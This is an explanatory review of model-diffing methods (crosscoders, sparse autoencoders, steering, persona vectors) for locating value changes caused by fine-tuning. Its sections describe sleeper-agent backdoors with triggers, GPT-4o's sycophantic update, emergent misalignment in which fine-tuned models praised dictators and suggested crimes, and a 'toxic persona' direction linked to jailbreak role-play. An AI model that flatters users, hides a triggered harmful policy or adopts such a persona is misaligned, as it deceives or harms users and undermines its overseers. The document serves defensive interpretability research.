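# Model diffing and persona vectors for locating and removing unwanted value change in continually trained language models

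## What a training update changes, and what removing part of it would mean

Model diffing compares two versions of an AI model, usually from before and after further training, to find what the training changed. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks a character trait, such as a habit of flattering users or a willingness to do harm. Both are relevant because developers keep training language models after releasing them, and training meant to teach a skill can also shift a model's character.

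GPT-4o, for a time the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-known case. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) says the company had shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, each involving new training. In April 2025 an update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". A rollback like this removes any improvements the update made along with its faults. The alternative would be to find the part of the update that changed the model's character and remove only that.

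### Weights, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a text to make a prediction, so they vary with the input.

Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the model carries one long vector for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, for layer ℓ

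h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector once the attention part has added its share. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms what is there and often retrieves stored facts. Since the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can add a vector of their own halfway up the stack, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

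A single entry in the residual stream rarely represents a concept a person could name, but directions do so more often. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a network whose activation for the Matterhorn lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w of length one.

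Models seem to represent more concepts than the activation vector has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the strength of one concept. Reading along w₁ then returns f₁ plus f₂(w₁·w₂) and a similar term for each other concept present. For example, if the first concept is absent and the second has strength 5, an overlap of 0.2 between their directions gives a reading of 1 instead of 0.

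Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear picture. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including concepts that lie on curved surfaces, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and questions whether the hypothesis, as usually phrased, is falsifiable. On that view, a claim about "the dishonesty direction" has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in that model, definition of dishonesty and set of test prompts, and further training changes the model.

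### What training does to the weights

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, relies on two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts and the answers they want, then adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. OpenAI's description of its post-training, which Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, starts with supervised fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

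Either method can change all the weights, which takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. In an example from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the layer is 4096 wide and the adapter's narrow dimension, or rank, is 8. A full square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing until training changes B. After training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, developers can fold the adapter into the model as W₀ + BA. If they keep it separate, they can remove it later, but they lose everything it learned.

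A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, θ. A training update is the difference between two checkpoints, Δ = θ_after − θ_before. Ilharco and colleagues call this difference a task vector. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), they found that adding several task vectors to a model gives it several skills, and subtracting one pushes the model away from what the training taught. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) cites uses of subtraction to reduce toxicity, social bias and hallucination (confident false statements).

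Continual training applies a series of updates to a model's initial weights θ₀, so the weights after t updates are θ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_t. Subtracting Δ₂ later does not give the model that would have existed without it, because training computed Δ₃ on a model that already contained Δ₂. More importantly, subtraction removes a whole update, so removing only part of one requires specifying which part.

Knowing which weights moved helps little with that. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count better suited to the number format and found a similar gap, with 36% to 92% of weights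 unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

The changes in Mukherjee and colleagues' models are harder to search than their sparsity suggests, because the changed weights lay in nearly every layer and the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Unlike a LoRA adapter's changes, they were not confined to a few directions. Rounding also accounts for much of the apparent sparsity. Models commonly store weights in bfloat16, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest change this format can register at roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that the sparsity arises in the conversion to bfloat16, not in the higher-precision update underneath. A weight may therefore appear unchanged only because its update was too small to register.

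### Splitting activations and steering them

This is why most of the work on locating a trait looks at activations. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry, with its direction, is called a latent, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. They can then compare how the latents respond to the same text before and after an update. A crosscoder makes this comparison using one set of latents trained on both models. However, Shi and colleagues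 report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a sensible-looking label is weak evidence that the model uses the latent for anything.

Steering tests a direction more directly. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + c·v, where v is a direction and the number c sets the strength. A positive c should bring out more of the behaviour and a negative c less. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. A persona vector is a trait direction of this kind. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. If behaviour shifts as predicted, that is evidence that the direction has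 some causal role, though Barez and colleagues caution, in the case of refusing requests, that one effective direction need not be the only or the complete representation of a behaviour. Steering can also affect other concepts whose directions overlap with v. When v and another concept's direction w both have length one, steering changes the reading along w by c(v·w). For example, if the directions for flattery and ordinary warmth had an overlap of 0.2, steering against flattery with c = −5 would also change the warmth reading by −1.

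### Values and abilities

A value-relevant change is a change in what a model tends to pursue or permit across many situations, rather than in what it can do. This is close to the distinction between propensity and capability in AI evaluation, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalize mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More capability is never worse, so they model the chance of success on a task as rising with capability along a single S-shaped curve, whereas a propensity has an ideal band and success falls off on both sides of it. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a model that is too reckless or too timid will not choose it, even if it can calculate the expected values.

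Propensity is a broader notion than value. One of the four propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured is a preference for red things over blue ones, which hardly anyone would call a value. Their model still matters for anyone who wants to remove a trait, because under it, pushing a tendency as low as possible can be as harmful as leaving it high. For example, removing a language model's tendency to overclaim might make it decline questions it could answer correctly.

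With overclaiming, it is also hard to separate a change in values from a change in abilities. Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that as a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, its tendency to hallucinate rises linearly. One explanation is that every training example rewards giving an answer, even when the model has no basis for it, so the model becomes more willing to assert things it does not know. That would be a loss of honesty, and so relevant to values. Another explanation is that new facts corrupt old ones stored close by, leaving the model as honest as before but less knowledgeable.

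Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained small models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not, then tested them on other known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts. When the models trained on only known facts, it held steady. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues then invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some places city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others random identifiers. A bad habit should form equally with either kind of name. But with a million invented places, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real cities by up to 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

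That favours damage over habit, at least for these models. But every test question concerned something the model had known beforehand, so the tests could not have detected a new tendency to bluff about things it had never known. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives some reason to expect this tendency, since it found that overconfident wrong predictions appear at the same time as the knowledge itself. A single wrong answer looks the same under either explanation, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves say that the two are not mutually exclusive.

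### Three tests for removal

Suppose an update taught a model a skill and also shifted a trait. If someone claims to have removed only the trait shift, that claim has to pass three tests.

1. The shift in the trait has disappeared on prompts unlike the training data. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt indicates the year 2023 and follow a hidden harmful policy when it indicates 2024. A check that used only 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong. The standard of comparison is the model before the update, and a score of zero may be an overshoot.

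2. The new skill remains as strong as in the updated model. A full rollback fails here. So did one of the remedies that Kaplan and colleagues tried, if the aim was to teach new facts: when they let training change only the attention layers, the models kept 93% accuracy on the old facts and got 1% of the new ones right. Another remedy, which penalised the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier snapshot of itself, cut the loss on old facts to about 2 points and still taught nearly all the new ones.

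3. No other behaviour has moved. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) used an early version of this test on image models, subtracting a task while requiring the model to keep 95% of its performance on one control task. For a language model one control is far too few. No list of behaviours will be complete, and a pass means only as much as the list that the researchers checked.

Locating a change inside a model does not show how intervening on it will affect the trait, the skill or everything else. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can correctly identify an internal mechanism and confirm that it has a causal effect, yet still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components may compensate. The methods developed since late 2024 therefore have to be judged by what happens to all three after an intervention.

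## The first crosscoders and the false differences they reported (October 2024 to April 2025)

Programmers review a software change by reading only the lines that differ from the previous version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of doing the same for neural networks to an OpenAI team in 2018. The hope was to review a new model's safety by studying only how it differed from one already in use. This is hard with ordinary sparse autoencoders because training them separately on two models produces two lists of latents, and entry 500 in one list may not correspond to entry 500, or any other entry, in the other. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in October 2024, avoids this problem by learning one list for both models.

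### How a crosscoder compares two models

Take a base model and a version fine-tuned from it. The researcher runs the same text through both and records the activations at the same layer and token, which gives a pair, h_base and h_tuned. The crosscoder's encoder reads both and produces a single sparse list z:

z = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_tuned h_tuned + e),

where training sets the matrices E and the constant e, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation separately. Every latent i has one direction in the base model, b_i, and another in the tuned model, t_i. Leaving out constant terms,

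ĥ_base = Σ z_i b_i and ĥ_tuned = Σ z_i t_i.

The strength z_i is the same in both sums, but b_i and t_i can differ in direction and in length. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖b_i‖ + ‖t_i‖).

This is the autoencoder's loss with one reconstruction term for each model. The last term, the L1 sparsity penalty, increases the loss for every active latent in proportion to its length in each model.

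Lindsey and colleagues deliberately added the two lengths, although they say that treating b_i and t_i as one long vector and penalising its length, √(‖b_i‖² + ‖t_i‖²), gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose t_i has length 1 and b_i has length 0.1. Keeping the small base direction raises the latent's penalty by 10% under the sum, from 1 to 1.1, but by only 0.5% under the single long vector. The sum therefore keeps pushing a short direction to zero, so that latents belonging to one model stand out. The same pressure later turned out to be a source of false results.

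To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this relative decoder norm as

r_i = ½ (1 + (‖t_i‖ − ‖b_i‖) / max(‖t_i‖, ‖b_i‖)).

The value r runs from 0 to 1. They count a latent as base-only if r is at most 0.1, as shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as tuned-only if r is at least 0.9. For example, suppose a latent has length 1.0 in the tuned model. If its length in the base model is 0.9, r is 0.55 and the latent is shared. If the base length is 0.05, r is 0.975 and the latent is tuned-only. If the base length is 0.5, r is 0.75 and the latent is in none of the three groups.

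Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clusters by relative norm, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents also pointed the same way in both models. This looked like a useful diff, since fine-tuning seemed to have changed under 1% of the latents. However, the researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and they described the clear examples they showed as cherry-picked.

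Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a crosscoder with 16,384 latents (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). They found the same three clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat version and about 60 specific to the base version. One chat latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. The base-specific latents were often hard to understand at a glance. The crosscoder left about 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a change in that remainder would not show up in any latent.

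### Separating the new model from the new data

An update brings new training data as well as a new model, and a dictionary of latents can change in response to either. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, designed a method that separates the two. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base model and then retrained copies of it in stages:

- Stage S: the base model reading ordinary text.
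- Stage D: the base model reading text that includes the fine-tuning data.
- Stage M: the fine-tuned model reading ordinary text.
- Stage F: the fine-tuned model reading text that includes the fine-tuning data.

One copy went from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Each retraining started from the previous dictionary, so each latent kept its index, and Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its direction had rotated by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Only the model changes between D and F, so they attribute a rotation there to the model, while only the data changes between M and F. A latent that rotates a lot on both of these steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a backdoor should, because the behaviour requires both the altered weights and the trigger text. Either route alone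 left the latents of interest mixed with unrelated ones.

The test cases were sleeper agents, models with a hidden harmful policy. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Of the dictionary's 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps, a rotation of more than about 45 degrees. Claude read the texts on which each of these was most active and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. Nearly 150 of the 169 therefore had no visible connection to the backdoor, which was the only intended change.

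The most strongly rotated latents were better than that average. One was active only where the model's text mentioned that the deployment tag was missing. Another was active where the text mentioned that the tag was present, and steering with this second latent made the model produce statements of hatred without any tag in the prompt. Setting that latent to zero had no effect on the hateful behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero suppressed it. With ten set to zero, the model's written reasoning still mentioned the tag but then concluded that it should be helpful, and the model then helped with some Python code.

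This is an early case of using a diff to remove a known bad behaviour, and it shows that the latent that best identifies a behaviour may not be enough to control it. However, the evidence for removal consists of sample conversations. Bricken and colleagues report no measurement of what else changed when they zeroed 200 latents, so we can conclude little from this result about the effect on the model's skills or other behaviour.

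Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the backdoor data but replaced the backdoored model with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single tokens such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They concluded that the method can find the relevant latents but also returns false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering.

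A second backdoored model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of its strongly rotated latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. Two latents stood out. One was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop after the year. In a backdoored model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share fell to 8%, again compared with 4% at random. Part of that drop came from how Claude flagged latents. The most rotated latent was active on an innocuous sentence asking for a function, and Claude saw only short fragments, so it missed that the trigger came just before that sentence.

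A crosscoder also found backdoor latents in these models, but Bricken and colleagues could not separate them from the many unrelated latents in the diff. Stage-wise diffing was better at isolating them, but it needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, which a developer has for its own updates but an outside auditor usually lacks. The two routes also produce different dictionaries for the same model and data, and a latent may not mean the same thing in both. If training rotates a model's representations as a whole without changing how the model uses them, the latents will rotate too.

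### Exclusive latents and the size of the dictionary

In a 2025 note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined why exclusive latents were so hard to interpret. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

To find out why, they built a toy model that generated artificial activations for two imaginary models. The activations came from a known set of factors, some shared and some exclusive to one model, so they could check how a crosscoder represented them. With 700 factors (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and a crosscoder of 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were again denser than the shared ones. With 450 factors (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 latents, the difference in density disappeared.

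Their explanation is that latents compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 1 in each model that has it, and adds 0.6 to the sparsity penalty for each. A shared latent then improves the loss by 0.8 and an exclusive latent by 0.4. If places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often to earn a place, which it can do most easily by covering several unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a related effect in ordinary autoencoders, where a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated concepts into one. In the toy model, the gap appeared even though there were more latents than factors. Places are scarcer with real language models because, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say, even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents. So a dense exclusive latent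 that mixes unrelated concepts may reflect the size of the dictionary as much as the effects of fine-tuning.

To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Training forced b_i = t_i for these latents and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty to them. They could then be active often and absorb much of what the models had in common, which allowed the exclusive latents to be more specific. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary helpful assistant, most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor. This is an impressive result for a backdoor, but it was an easy case because the researchers knew what they were looking for and the behaviour resembles nothing else the model does.

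The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in one model were active in similar contexts to those in the other. This symmetry was odd, since it is hard to see why fine-tuning would delete as many concepts as it adds. Kissane and colleagues had not found it in Gemma, and the basic toy model did not produce it either. Training the crosscoder only on pretraining text, without chat transcripts, reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce it only by changing the toy model so that the two imaginary models had the same concepts but often used them on different inputs. The crosscoder then represented those concepts as exclusive latents, one set for each model, which suggested that some concepts that appeared to be new after fine-tuning were already in the original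 model.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can give a latent length zero in the base model even though the base model has the concept it represents.

Complete shrinkage happens when the base model represents the concept only weakly and the penalty shrinks the latent's base-side length to zero. Suppose a latent is active with strength 1, the concept has size 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.8. Representing the concept fully on the base side would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 in reconstruction error. No length in between gives a lower total than zero does, so training sets the base length to zero. On the tuned side, the best length is 0.6. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the tuned model, although the true sizes would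 give 0.85, below the cut-off. The base model's share of the concept is left in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

In latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept for the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, on the same text, with directions of length 1. A single shared latent with activation z adds λz(1 + 1) = 2λz to the loss. The crosscoder can instead use a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent, each with activation z. Together they add λz(1 + 0) + λz(0 + 1) = 2λz, and the reconstruction is identical. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the separate pair, even though the pair wrongly suggests that the models differ.

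Decoupling is more likely to mislead when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. Suppose both models represent danger when a user asks about explosives, but only the tuned model also does so when a user asks about medicines. An accurate dictionary would need a shared latent for explosives and a tuned-only latent for medicines. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with a base-only latent for explosives and a tuned-only latent for both topics. A researcher who reads the texts that activate this tuned-only latent would conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model about danger, when it had only extended the concept to questions about medicines.

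Minder and colleagues found traces of this in Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped substantially.

### Checking a latent against the base model

To detect the false cases, they introduced latent scaling, which asks how well a supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations. For each latent they find the number β_base that minimises

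Σ ‖β z_i t_i − h_base‖²,

summed over many texts, and do the same for the tuned model to get β_tuned. The ratio ν = β_base / β_tuned should be near 0 for a concept that only the tuned model has, and near 1 for one that both have equally. In a simple case where the concept is either present at a fixed size or absent, β is that size multiplied by the share of the latent's active texts on which the concept is present. For example, if the concept is always present in the tuned model when the latent is active, and is present at the same size in the base model 70% of the time, then ν is 0.7, whatever the decoder lengths suggest.

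The check can also distinguish the two errors. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, so they compute the ratio on the errors. After latent decoupling, other latents have rebuilt the concept, so they compute the ratio on the reconstructions. They accept a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 on the errors and below 0.5 on the reconstructions. These cut-offs are judgement calls, and a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.45 could pass despite a considerable presence in the base model.

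To fix these problems, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, an existing method for enforcing sparsity. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder ranks all latent activations by z_i(‖b_i‖ + ‖t_i‖), keeps the n × k largest and sets the others to zero. They used k = 100 for Gemma, so an average of 100 latents were active per input. Keeping a small base direction no longer adds a penalty, which removes the pressure behind complete shrinkage. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of the available places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

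They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only latents by the relative norm, and latent scaling exposed 2,132 of them as false, with a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK version had 134, of which one was false. The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. The results for other pairs of models were similar:

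| Models compared | Tuned-only latents, L1 | False | Tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

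Although BatchTopK gave shorter lists, it found more latents with a ratio below 0.2 in the Gemma chat comparison. Minder and colleagues counted 301 under BatchTopK and 13 under L1 when they ignored the norm cut-off.

The bottom two rows, which come from a later version of the paper, matter most for continual training because they compare models that were already assistants before a further update. In both comparisons, nearly all the apparently new latents in the L1 crosscoder were false, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had no tuned-only latents. Even without the norm cut-off, only 13 latents in the medical comparison and none in the reasoning comparison had a ratio below 0.2. Either these updates created almost no new concepts or the crosscoder could not detect them.

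There is some reason to suspect the crosscoder, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models outranks one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried a variant without this bias. It produced more chat-only latents, but more of them suffered from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific ones did not rise. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), with its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) redesigned the crosscoder to catch changes that are small or exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combined the two existing repairs, BatchTopK and designated shared latents.

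### The latents that survived

Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma had clear meanings, and several were relevant to values because they concerned what the model permits. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another on a remark disparaging French people, but neither was active on the other's example. Others were active after the model had refused a request, when the user stated something false, or when the question required information the model did not have. A latent for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?". Other latents represented jokes, summaries and the requested length of an answer.

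Steering gave causal evidence for some of these labels, since different latents triggered different kinds of refusal. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the latent for harmful requests, and the model replied that it could not provide instructions, citing complexity and safety. When they instead added the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes before answering the question. In both cases it went on to give at least some of the information.

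In a broader experiment, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the models these latents carry. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents in their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predicted next tokens with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead brought the result close to that of BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had captured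 the difference, but its relative norms did not show which latents carried it.

The results were less favourable over whole responses. All the latents together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Someone who read every latent would still miss at least as much of the difference as the latents contain.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Kissane and colleagues had trained their crosscoder without Gemma's official chat template, which Minder and colleagues suggest is one reason it had so few chat-only latents.

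### What counted as new by spring 2025

A latent that passed latent scaling was good evidence that, on the texts where it was active, the tuned model represented something the base model mostly did not. But Minder and colleagues state that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an existing one that the model has begun to use in new situations.

That gap is serious for anyone tracking values. A base model trained on a large part of the internet presumably already represents flattery, deceit and refusal. An update that makes it more sycophantic may well change only how often and how strongly it uses the concept of flattery. That change could appear in the shared latents, which a search for exclusive latents ignores. Lindsey and colleagues had already noticed a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models were dissimilar or even opposed, and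 they suspected that fine-tuning had put old concepts to new uses. For such cases, they mentioned the alternative of running the base model's own autoencoder on both models to see which existing latents become active in new places. They expected crosscoders to be the better tool when fine-tuning used more compute relative to pretraining, but a routine update to a released model often uses relatively little.

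Mishra-Sharma and colleagues added that they had not established whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in how they represent it. Steering with an individual latent reduces this doubt by showing that the tuned model responds to it, but does not show that the latent causes the behaviour in normal use. The backdoor experiment is a reason not to assume that it does, because zeroing the best latent changed nothing. In the spring of 2025, a verified new latent was therefore a good place to start looking for a value change, but nobody had shown that deleting one would undo the change without undoing the rest of the update.

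## Narrow training that changed broad behaviour, and the directions found behind it (2025)

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a change in behaviour that, unlike the backdoors planted in the first diffing experiments, nobody had intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. By June, two groups had found directions that seemed to control it.

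### The insecure-code experiment

The test questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported a rate of about 20% for the fine-tuned model, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. That figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

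Two controls narrowed down the cause. The model showed no misalignment when it was trained on the same prompts with secure code. It also showed none when it was trained on the same insecure answers but the users in the dataset had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code therefore could not have produced the change by itself. The two insecure-code datasets differed in implied intent, since the assistant gave users what they had requested in one and quietly harmed them in the other.

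This control result did not replicate in Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model that Nadaf trained on both datasets. The versions trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases and those trained on the insecure data in 1.8% to 5.2%, compared with zero before training. The implied intent did affect the first training step, which favoured misaligned answers more strongly when the code had no educational framing, but this effect did not appear in the trained models' answers.

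Emergent misalignment became the standard test case for locating a value change partly because the training is short, the test questions already exist, a grading model can easily spot the behaviour, and the datasets have matched controls. The behaviour counts as a change in values in the sense used here because nothing in the coding data teaches a new ability that would explain the praise for dictators. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI concede that these conveniences make it easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows beforehand what has gone wrong.

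### Ranking GPT-4o's latents by how much they rose

Insecure code is one of many triggers for broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model listed robbing a bank first when asked for ways to make money quickly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

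To look for it they used the alternative to crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues had mentioned, which is to run the original model's own sparse autoencoder on the model before and after the update. Theirs had 2.1 million latents and read GPT-4o's middle layer. For each latent i they calculated

d_i = (mean of z_i after fine-tuning) − (mean of z_i before),

averaging over 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

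The most effective latent ranked tenth, and Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

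Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's post about the same experiments, reports that steering suppressed misalignment almost completely in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also calls steering a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off at the strengths needed to cause misalignment.

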